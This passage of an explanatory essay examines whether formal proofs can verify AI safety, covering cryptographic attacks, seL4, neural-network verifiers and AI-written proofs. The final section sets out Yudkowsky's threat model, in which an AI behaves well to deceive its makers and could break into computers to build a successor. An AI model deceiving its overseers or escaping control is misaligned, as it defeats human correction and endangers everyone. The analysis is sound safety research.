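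Omohundro also stressed that proofs let people use a system without trusting its maker, as proof-carrying code does. Dickson's objection about hidden defects is weaker for software than for a DNA synthesiser, because a hospital that receives a program and its proof can run exactly the code it checked, but it cannot check a synthesiser as completely.

Their discussion also covered the 2024 collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which killed six people after a container ship lost power and hit one of the bridge's piers. A commenter pointed out that no level of detail is obviously right for proving that a ship will keep its power. The proof is impossible at the level of basic physics, and trivial on a circuit diagram because power sources on diagrams never fail. Omohundro replied that proofs cannot prevent physical failures but can help people limit their probability and the damage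 they do. He and Dickson therefore both expect claims about physical systems to be probabilistic, but they disagree about how far people can rely on those probabilities when an intelligent opponent is looking for a way around the safeguards.

### Which tasks survive the critique

One reader complained that Dickson had overstated the difficulty of the DNA problem, because the proposals included synthesisers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". But Dalrymple and colleagues had also suggested proving that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit, which is the harder problem Dickson described.

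The easier version needs very little biology. Suppose that experts list the genomes of dangerous viruses, and the synthesiser must refuse any order that shares a run of 50 letters with a listed genome. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible runs of that length. Nobody could test them all, but a proof that the synthesiser's program compares every 50-letter run in an order with every one on the list would cover them. The proof would not cover dangerous sequences that the experts left out, and it would apply to the DNA produced only if the machine makes what the program tells it to make.

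Other tasks divide in a similar way:

| Task | What a proof could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis | The program refuses every order that matches the list | Whether an unlisted sequence is dangerous |
| Login system | The software admits nobody without the right credentials | Whether someone has stolen the credentials |
| Bridge design | The design follows every engineering rule | Whether the rules are enough to stop a saboteur |
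| Grid control | The frequency stays within limits if disturbances stay within the model's range | Whether they will stay within it |

These are useful results, and Omohundro told his critics that he and Tegmark mainly wanted proofs for mundane tasks. Engineers can state the requirement for each of these tasks without defining health, truth or human welfare, but nobody has a comparable requirement for a chatbot that must never mislead anyone.

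### Rabin's cipher and the rowhammer attack

Even a narrow proof can fail to protect a system if an attacker can do something that the model leaves out. In Rabin's cipher, the user chooses two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product, n. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and sends the remainder after dividing by n. The user decrypts it by finding a square root, which is easy for someone who knows the primes. Rabin proved that anyone able to find these square roots can also factor n.

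A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose n is 77 and the number chosen is 10. Its square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, as do the squares of 32, 45 and 67. Someone who can find such square roots is given the 23 but not the 10. If they answer 32, the difference from 10 is 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes. An answer of 45 gives the other prime, 7, in the same way. Answers of 10 and 67 give neither prime, so each attempt has a one-in-two chance of success.

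Ron Rivest's attack uses the same steps. An attacker who tricks the user into decrypting 23 gets a square root of 23 and can use it to factor n.

Cryptographers later adopted stricter definitions of security that account for this attack, but these did not cover everything either. MIRI recounts that in 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of RSA, a related cipher, by studying the error messages it returned. Other attackers have measured how much power a computer uses or the radiation it gives off. Cryptographers could improve their models after each discovery, but the discovery was often a successful attack. The developer of a powerful AI may not get the chance to correct a model after such a failure.

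Rowhammer is an attack that flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. The chip stores bits as tiny electric charges in closely packed rows, so activity in two rows can disturb the charges in the row between them. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that this is impossible according to the circuit diagram.

A single changed bit could defeat the infusion pump's dose limit. If the pump stores its total in eight bits, flipping the first bit of 240 turns it into 112. With a limit of 250, the pump would then deliver up to 138 more units, for a true total of 378. Engineers can include such errors in the model and store extra bits that let the chip correct one error in each group of bits. The new proof assumes that two errors never occur in the same group at once, but researchers have since found ways to cause several at once.

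### The lattice algorithm

A security proof may also depend on an unproven mathematical assumption. In lattice cryptography, which designers hope will resist quantum computers, many systems rely on the assumption that a problem called learning with errors (LWE) is hard to solve. The attacker sees many equations, such as 3a + 5b ≈ 9, and must find the secret values of a and b. Each equation is slightly wrong, and the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed number, as the pump's eight-bit counter did. Structured versions of the problem generate many equations from one by following a pattern. This makes the systems faster and their keys shorter, but attackers may be able to exploit the pattern.

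In 2012 three cryptographers claimed to prove "very strong hardness guarantees" for ring-LWE, a structured version of the learning-with-errors problem. In June 2026 the cr.yp.to blog objected that their proof assumes that problems on ideal lattices are hard. It argued that after years of progress in attacking ideal lattices, no expert would now advocate basing security on them.

In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems, including some versions of ring-LWE. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly like n^(log n), where n measures the size of each structured part. If n doubles from 256 to 512, an attack that takes 2^n steps becomes 2^256 times as long, while one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps becomes only 2^17, or 131,072, times as long. Making n larger therefore adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers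 had believed.

The algorithm does not break the systems people use. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that using it to attack even the smallest versions of the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. By comparison, the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by adding parts, so the speed-up does not apply to them in the same way.

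Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the attack does not break the related signature scheme FN-DSA either. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. NIST (2026), the agency that sets the American standards, remains confident in them.

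Anthropic's earlier attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, did more direct damage. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in July that the attack significantly weakened the scheme, though no production system depended on it. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US officials also warned in December of AI discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. That warning is separate from the lattice algorithm.

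The old security proofs show that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving some lattice problem. The new algorithm does not reveal a mistake in those proofs, but cryptographers now have more reason to doubt that the structured problems are hard for quantum computers. CIRG expects the attack to improve. It recommends combining systems that rest on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. AI developers could likewise avoid relying on a single assumption, but a powerful AI may be much harder to replace after an assumption fails.

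### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers argue that verifying an AI is mathematically impossible. Most of these arguments rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing a certain password. Rice proved that no single method can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. For example, a method can decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

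To see why the theorem is true, suppose a verifier, V, always gives the right answer. A programmer can then write a program, D, that contains a copy of V and runs it on D's own code. If V reports that D never prints the password, D prints it. If V reports that D prints the password, D stops without printing anything. V is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. The argument works for any property of this kind, because D can always do the opposite of what V reports.

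The theorem does allow a cautious verifier, which approves a program if it can prove within a fixed time that the program is harmless, and otherwise rejects it. When D runs this verifier on itself, the verifier rejects D, and D stops without printing the password. The verifier has rejected a harmless program but has not approved a harmful one.

People can therefore prove that a program behaves safely if they design it to make the proof possible. Examples include the infusion pump's program and the multiplier chips that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2006.

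Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, similarly conclude that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but that developers can build aligned systems from parts and operations already proved aligned. One of their designs sends every output to a judge program, which replaces bad outputs with harmless ones. If the model and the judge always finish running, everything the system produces is guaranteed to pass the judge. The main practical difficulty is writing a judge that correctly identifies bad outputs, so the design depends on solving the specification problem that Dickson raised.

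### Claims that alignment is impossible

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, go much further and say they have proved that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI. They rely on Gödel's theorem and the halting theorem, but neither theorem alone implies that a particular program is unsafe. For example, a program that prints nothing will never reveal a password.

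One paper recommends letting AIs with different goals keep one another in check. It reports ten staged ethical debates between language models, in which open models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. This is some evidence about how easily models influence one another, but not about whether developers can build an AI with a provable property.

Gumbau Mezquita argues more carefully, accepting that a verifier can certify one fixed system at one moment. But no method can decide, for every system that modifies itself, whether its next change will keep it safe. The paper concludes that a certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour. An AI could instead adopt only changes that come with a proof of safety, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2005. Rice's theorem does not rule out this approach, though the AI would have to reject some safe changes, and Löb's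 theorem would still make it hard for the AI to trust its successors. Gumbau Mezquita includes proof-carrying code among several methods that sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, which a developer may be willing to do.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) brings together several results of this kind. Alfonseca and colleagues showed in 2021 that no method can always decide whether an action by a sufficiently general system will cause harm. Agarwal showed in 2026 that checking an alignment property for every input is NP-hard for simple neural networks, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Großmann grants that these are worst-case results and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified aims under restricted conditions.

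Other impossibility claims do not depend on Rice's theorem. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) argues that no method can simultaneously represent the full diversity of human values, run in a reasonable time and resist manipulation. That matters for an AI meant to serve everyone, but hardly matters for a DNA synthesiser that only has to refuse to make the viruses on a list. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues, among other things, that safe policies have "measure zero", so a random choice would almost certainly miss them. That alone does not make them hard to find deliberately, since whole numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers and are easy to find.

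*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if an aligned model and a misaligned one would behave identically in every test, the results cannot show which one a developer has. This limit on testing is no obstacle to proof, and it gives developers a reason to examine a model's internals or prove properties of it.

### Turning intentions into specifications

Errors are common in proofs that people check by hand, although *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* finds that most theorems with faulty proofs turn out to be true. A proof assistant can catch such errors, but it cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

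In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean translating informal wishes into checkable specifications. A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both, so a program can be provably correct under one reading and wrong for a user who meant the other. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) calls a program correct only if the user would accept it. A proof that a program meets its formal specification establishes correctness in this sense only if the specification matches the user's intention.

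Experts can miss a mistake even in a very short specification. GPT-4 wrote one for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automatic check found the mistake. It confirms that the specification accepts examples of correct behaviour, then changes the outputs in those examples and counts how many of the wrong outputs the specification rejects.

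Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder, which finds inputs on which possible programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. Lahiri also reports that specifications written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. Another system he describes turned the written standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications, then generated programs that provably meet them.

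The same problem arises when AI translates mathematics into Lean. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) asks assessors to judge whether a Lean statement matches the original text, regardless of whether the statement is true or can be proved. They must also read the definitions the statement relies on, since an error in one can change the statement's meaning.

Lahiri considers checking specifications the central difficulty, because only the user knows what they meant. TiCoder works because a programmer can recognise the right answer in a short list, but nobody can tell whether an unfamiliar DNA sequence is harmless by looking at it. Großmann gives the example of an AI that improves how a medical protein binds to its target. The work may seem safe until scientists discover a pathogen that relies on a very similar interaction. The right specification would then have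 depended on a fact nobody knew at the time.

People also disagree about what counts as harm, and their views change, sometimes because of the AI systems they use. Some philosophers propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process, instead of seeking one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but notes that someone must still define a fair process. A society can use such a process to agree on rules, as it does with laws, but judges usually decide hard cases because the wording does not settle them.

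In 2005 Yudkowsky hoped for perhaps 90% confidence in translating a human intention into a formal invariant. TiCoder's 84% is how often developers correctly judged short programs, with a person available to answer questions. No study has produced a comparable figure for human welfare, and it is not clear who could judge whether the answers were right.

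## Whether proofs can cover systems of realistic size

Even a perfect specification is of little use if nobody can prove that a system meets it. The infusion pump's proof took two steps, but an ordinary operating system has millions of lines of code, and a leading AI model has many billions of weights. How large a system proofs can cover depends heavily on whether it is software that people wrote with some structure in mind or a trained network.

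### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system has full control of the machine, so one bug there can undo every other protection. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first machine-checked proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires. They kept the kernel small, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. It handles memory, permissions and messages between programs, and leaves jobs such as running devices to ordinary software.

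The team wrote a 4,900-line specification of what each operation must do and a more detailed design of how it does it. They proved that the C code does only what the design allows, and that the design does only what the specification allows. Most of the work went into invariants, properties like the pump's rule that T ≤ L. The pump has one invariant and one operation, while seL4 has over 150 invariants, and every operation must preserve all of them. For example, the kernel must not reuse a block of memory while anything still refers to what was stored there.

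Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and 11 into work specific to seL4. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C.

Verifying a system of 10 million lines would take about 12,600 person-years at the same rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines. It would probably take more, because a new feature can disturb invariants throughout the system. Adding a self-contained operation to the kernel took less than a week of extra proof. Adding a new kind of permission for replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but re-verifying the kernel took about a year, or 17% of the original effort.

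Students and engineers who used the kernel before the main verification of its C code found 16 bugs, and the verification then found another 144. Many were simple mistakes. For example, one piece of hardware returns 255 to signal that no device needs attention. Most of the code checked for this correctly, but one line checked for zero. Mistakes like this could crash the kernel or let an attacker in.

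Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the assembly code, the start-up code and the compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the kernel's machine instructions match its C code. The proof still assumes that the hardware is correct, so it does not rule out an attack like rowhammer.

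### Where verified software still fails

Testing is a good way to find what a proof leaves uncovered. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces do what the originals do. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues described a tool that writes random C programs and checks whether compilers translate them correctly. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the tool found 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert.

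CompCert's bugs were in its unverified first stage and its model of the hardware. All the other compilers had bugs in their middle stages, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. CompCert's middle stages were verified, and testing that used about six years of processor time found no bugs there. This is strong evidence that a proof can eliminate bugs from the code it covers. CompCert's developers then fixed and verified the first stage.

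Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington found a similar pattern in 2017. They studied three verified distributed systems, which run on several computers and must keep their data consistent when a machine fails or a message goes missing. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None were in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three in the specifications, and two in the verification tools.

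Sixteen bugs is a lot for formally verified software, and users don't care whether a crash comes from verified or unverified code. But most of the bugs were in a small, identifiable part of the code, which makes them easier for testers to find.

### Attacks on a helicopter

Attackers have also tested verified software. The HACMS programme, run by the American military research agency DARPA, began by giving professional attackers six weeks with several vehicles and all their source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. For example, they could take over a small quadcopter in mid-flight after telling it to ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer.

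Researchers then rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines. They proved that the software was free of the memory errors hackers often exploit, that it would ignore any message without valid credentials, and that any valid message it received would reach the motor controller. They did not try to prove that the quadcopter would always fly well. The attackers spent another six weeks on the new software and could not break in.

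In the next phase, Boeing applied the same methods to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots but able to fly without them. The seL4 kernel divided one of its computers into two compartments, one for the verified software that communicated with the ground and one for Linux, an ordinary unverified operating system. This time the attackers started with full control of the Linux compartment. After six weeks they had neither escaped from it nor disrupted the aircraft. When they destroyed the camera software in the quadcopter's Linux compartment during a test flight, the quadcopter kept flying. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

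The six weeks of failed attacks were only a test, and the rules excluded attacks that needed physical access, but the comparison with the unprotected vehicles is still impressive. The researchers achieved this without verifying Linux or the camera software, because they only had to verify the parts that kept an untrusted program contained.

The same approach could contain an untrusted AI, and some of the Safeguarded AI programme's cybersecurity projects aim to do this. A kernel like seL4 controls which programs can exchange messages, but it cannot check whether those messages are honest. An AI that advises people could therefore mislead them without breaking any rule the kernel enforces.

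The size of program that engineers can verify depends on how much they want to prove about it. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues put the practical limit for the most thorough proofs at around 100,000 lines of code. Facebook's tool Infer could already analyse millions of lines automatically, but it checked for only a few kinds of error, such as attempts to use data that isn't there.

### How to bound a neural network

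The island grid's verifier tested closely spaced values of a single input, a method that becomes impractical with even ten inputs. Verifiers for larger networks instead calculate what happens to a whole range of inputs at once.

Suppose a network steers a boat. Its input, x, is the boat's steering error, which lies between −1 and 1. Its output, y, is the power sent to the rudder motor, which must never exceed 1.5. The network has two hidden units, a = max(x, 0) and b = max(−x, 0), and y = a + b.

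The simplest method tracks the range of each unit. Here a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but does not prove that y stays below 1.5. The bound is loose because the method treats a and b as if they could both be 1, although they depend on the same x and at least one of them is always 0.

Splitting the range gives a better answer. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then a is 0 and y is again at most 1, so the motor is safe. But each such unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them can have up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

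Verifiers can often avoid splitting by using straight lines as bounds. For x between −1 and 1, a is never more than (x + 1)/2, and b is never more than (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1, the same result without the extra cases. In larger networks the lines fit less well, and the gaps accumulate from layer to layer. The best tools therefore start with lines and split the range only where the resulting bound is too loose. They also look for an input that breaks the requirement, since finding one proves that the requirement fails. If they run out of time, they can't determine whether the requirement holds.

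### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used an early verifier on the networks of ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system has 45 networks, each with five inputs, 300 units and about 13,000 weights. One requirement was that the network must not advise that the way is clear if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this covers every combination of distance and speed in the specified range. Some proofs took days, and others did not finish.

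These networks are now a standard problem in an annual competition, which in 2026 allowed 116 seconds for each requirement. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by proving 1,982 requirements and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. The entrants propose many of the problems and vote on which to include, so this is not a success rate for neural networks in general, but it does show that the tools have become useful for networks of this kind.

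| Network | Weights | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | The advice is sensible throughout a range of flight conditions |
| Chatbot question filter | 4,000 | The filter recognises a question in any wording within a set range |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image do not change its label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels do not change an image's label |

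VGG-16 was also the largest network in the previous year's contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The VGG-16 problems date from 2022. Some allow only a single pixel to change, and others allow all 150,528 values in the image to change. The single-pixel problems are far easier, so the number of weights is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify.

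The small vision transformers are a better guide to language models, which are also transformers. Their designers deliberately kept them narrow and only two or three layers deep because transformers are difficult to verify. Most companies do not publish the sizes of their leading models, but the open model DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from 2025, has 671 billion weights, about 4,900 times as many as VGG-16 and nearly 9 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers.

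Nearly a third of the main-track problems involve language. For example, a chatbot filter decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier draws a box around the numbers for several wordings of a question and tries to prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Nobody verifies the language model that produced the numbers, and a new wording could fall outside the box.

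The image proofs are also limited because they show only that the label stays the same for images very close to a particular one. Researchers choose this requirement partly because it is easy to state exactly. Such a proof can help against an attacker who makes tiny changes to a picture, but a car could still fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat.

Making networks easier to verify also tends to make them less accurate. The competition included some of the best networks that researchers had trained for provable robustness. One of these networks correctly labelled 84% of a standard set of small photographs, and a verifier could prove that 66% of the photographs would keep their correct label if every pixel changed by up to 2 parts in 255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 parts in 255 labelled 57% correctly, and a verifier could prove this robustness for 35%. Ordinary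 networks label well over 95% of these photographs correctly.

The verifiers have bugs too. The competition's organisers rejected one of the winner's answers as wrong or unsupported, and 94 from the tool that came fourth. Many verifiers also model arithmetic as exact, but real computers round numbers, so a borderline result may not hold on the actual machine. The eight-bit infusion pump had the same problem. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

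*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts the methods companies use to spread large models across many processors. This should let verifiers handle larger networks, but the bounds also have to stay tight through many more layers.

### Proofs based on understanding a network

A proof that doesn't draw on any knowledge of how a network works has to cover an enormous number of cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten such proofs by first working out how the network computes its answers. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer and about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

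The model has 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the researchers could prove its exact accuracy by running it on all of them. They then examined the weights and found that the model uses a simple method. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much as 40. It then mostly copies the number that gets the most attention.

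Because attention works by averaging, the researchers could prove that a model answers correctly on a complicated input if it does so on certain simpler ones. To cover the input 3, 17, 40, 9, they had to check only inputs such as 3, 3, 40, 9 and 17, 17, 40, 9, which contain at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation and replaced parts of the model with simpler approximations.

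| Method of proof | Operations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47, or about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25, or about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the model | 2^21, or about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for tightening the bound | 2^21, or about 2 million | 34.9% |

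The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Adding a fifth number to the input makes the first proof at least 64 times as long, while the second grows only with the square of the input's length and the cube of the number of possible values. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that cube is about 10^14, which a large computer could manage, whereas there are about 10^47 possible ten-word prompts. If people understood a language model as well as they understand these tiny models, proof length might not be the main obstacle.

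Loose bounds would be an obstacle to proofs about systems of realistic size. Whenever Gross and colleagues could not explain part of a model, they had to assume that it had the worst possible effect. Suppose that each layer could at most double any error that reached it. The bound would then have to allow for an error of 0.001 growing to more than 1,000 after 20 layers, even if the errors in the real network mostly cancel out. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, hopes to get round this with heuristic arguments, which do not have to assume the worst.

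These proofs also cover only average accuracy, which is a much weaker guarantee than safety. A model with a proven accuracy of 95.3% might be wrong on nearly 800,000 of its 16.8 million inputs. The proof doesn't identify which ones, and an attacker would need to find only one where the error does harm.

Later researchers have used compact proofs mainly to measure how well a network is understood. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for judging explanations of a network, because a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) cites a study of networks trained on abstract algebra problems, in which a more detailed explanation tightened the bound without lengthening the proof. It then looks at explanations that divide a network's activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognisable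 concepts. Part of the error in the bound comes from several features acting on the same unit, and the paper gives a formula for that part that researchers can use to measure and try to reduce it.

Other researchers have applied proofs to larger models by proving less about them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies transformers that have already learned from ordinary text. Researchers usually discover mechanisms in these models by examining single inputs. One such mechanism finds an earlier use of the current word and copies whatever came after it. The paper's method proves that a mechanism keeps working for every input within a small distance of the original. This distinguishes between published findings that look equally good on single inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers to identify the parts of an image model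 responsible for a behaviour, with guarantees that hold over a range of inputs.

Such results make claims about a model's internals more reliable. But a developer who has proved that one mechanism works on inputs close to one prompt still knows very little about how the model will behave in a different conversation.

### Proofs written by AI

For ordinary software and mathematics, the most important change is that AI can now write the proofs. One standard test, miniF2F, consists mainly of problems from school mathematics competitions, stated in a formal language such as Lean. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) reported that its model proved 52% of the test problems, compared with 23% for GPT-4. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported that the model's successor proved 82% when allowed 32 attempts at each problem.

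That test was becoming too easy, so researchers turned to PutnamBench, which uses problems from a difficult competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47 of them. Within months, Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86 and Seed-Prover had solved 331, about half the collection, according to the paper *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025). These scores are already old, and AI has since moved from competition problems to proofs about working software, such as Claude's proofs about open-source libraries.

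AI is well suited to writing proofs because a proof assistant rejects every faulty one, so a model can fail thousands of times and still be useful. The first DeepSeek-Prover solved 30% of the miniF2F problems at the first attempt and 50% with 65,536 attempts. The extra attempts took a lot of computation, but better models have since made them less necessary. A version of Goedel-Prover-V2 with 8 billion weights did slightly better on miniF2F than DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 671 billion, using the same number of attempts.

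AI can also build verification tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, to write a neural-network verifier in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems, and the organisers did not reject any of its answers. Nobody has proved the verifier correct, so the evidence that it is correct comes from testing.

The figures for seL4 show roughly how much labor AI-written proofs could save. The specification took one person about four months, the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof of the kernel took 11. If an AI had written that proof without human labor, the total would have fallen from about 13.5 person-years to 2.5. Re-verifying the kernel after each change would also have taken much less work, which matters because most software changes constantly. Fisher and colleagues advised engineers not to verify existing code,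 since it is easier to write a program and its proof together. Claude's work on existing libraries suggests that this advice is becoming less important.

If proofs took little effort, engineers could also extend verification into the code where Fonseca's team found most of its bugs, as CompCert's developers did with their compiler's first stage. But people would still have to decide what the code should do. This is easy for a compiler, because the translated program must do what the original does. Fisher and colleagues suggest that seL4 took more effort than CompCert partly because the correct behavior of a kernel can't be stated so briefly. An AI could also draft the thousands of lines in a kernel's specification, but somebody would have to check that they describe the right behavior.

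The early critics' argument that proofs are too laborious for realistic software is much weaker than it was in 2010, but it is still strong for trained networks. Network verifiers already run automatically, so there is little human labour for AI to save. Their main limits are the number of cases they must check and the looseness of their bounds.

AI might help here by finding better explanations of how a network works, since a checker could confirm the bound each one gives. But some of what a network has learned may have no short explanation, so there may be no short proof for even a very capable AI to find.

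## Whether developers can learn from failure in time

Even if nobody can specify safety completely or prove much about a trained network, developers can still build AI systems, watch for failures and correct them, as the leading companies say they do. Yudkowsky accepts that people usually solve hard problems this way. In *AGI Ruin*, a list MIRI published in 2022, he wrote that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas for aligning AI worked. He objects that the failures that matter most will leave nobody alive to correct them.

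### The first critical try

He starts from the claim that at some level of ability, a misaligned AI could kill everyone. It might, for example, break into enough computers to build a more capable successor on them. Developers cannot train such an AI by letting it do lethal things and penalising the results, so they have to train and test below that level. Any good behaviour they produce must then carry over to conditions they have never tested. If it does not, they cannot correct it afterwards.

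Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but he expects many of the worst problems to appear late. One is that an AI may behave well to deceive its makers. If the problems of superintelligence appear one after another as AI becomes more capable, and deception comes about halfway through, the later half would first appear in systems that might already be hiding them. Developers could try to produce these later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to guess what the problems are and find solutions that still worked in a much more capable AI.

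Developers would also have limited time. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. A careful developer could not test indefinitely or settle for a weak and harmless AI, because a less careful developer would catch up. He thought that having only one try and having limited time would each be very dangerous on its own.

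None of this requires AI to improve suddenly. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, points out that the AIs in the book's main scenario cannot improve themselves much until people have lost control. The book divides AI development into "Before", when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, and "After", when it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone.

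*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, compares safety testing to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job, so his good behaviour is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could trick an AI into believing it had a chance to seize power, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that has built a real escape route and understands it in detail.

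### Space probes and nuclear reactors

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to machines that engineers cannot easily correct once they are running, such as space probes, which are out of reach after launch. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software gave thruster figures in imperial units and another's read them as metric. The mistake would have been easy to fix if someone had noticed it before launch.

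Operators have physical access to a nuclear reactor, but its power can rise faster than they can act. In a steady reactor, each fission leads on average to exactly one more. About 0.65% of the neutrons emerge late, some by many seconds, and this delay gives operators time to adjust the power. If the average rises above about 1.0065, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and the power may double many times in a second. The power surge at Chernobyl in 1986 happened this way. An AI that could copy itself or design its successor might leave its operators similarly little time to act.

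Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, objected in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that the book never mentions the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned. The first reactor is an especially relevant success because Enrico Fermi's team, which started it in Chicago in 1942, crossed a dangerous threshold safely at the first attempt, using only evidence from below it. The team first built about 30 smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a reaction. From measurements taken as the full pile grew, they correctly calculated that it would become self-sustaining at about the 57th layer.

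American physicists were less successful with a hydrogen bomb they tested in 1954. They also had an exact theory, but they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react. They expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Evidence from below a threshold can therefore be enough if people know which quantities to measure, but researchers do not yet know this for AI.

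In the supplement's own example, aliens offer people great wealth for making a delivery between the stars, but will destroy the Earth if the delivery fails. Physicists who knew only Newton's mechanics would have an enormous amount of evidence for their theory and only a few small anomalies against it, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. The delivery would still fail, because Newton's laws become inaccurate near the speed of light.

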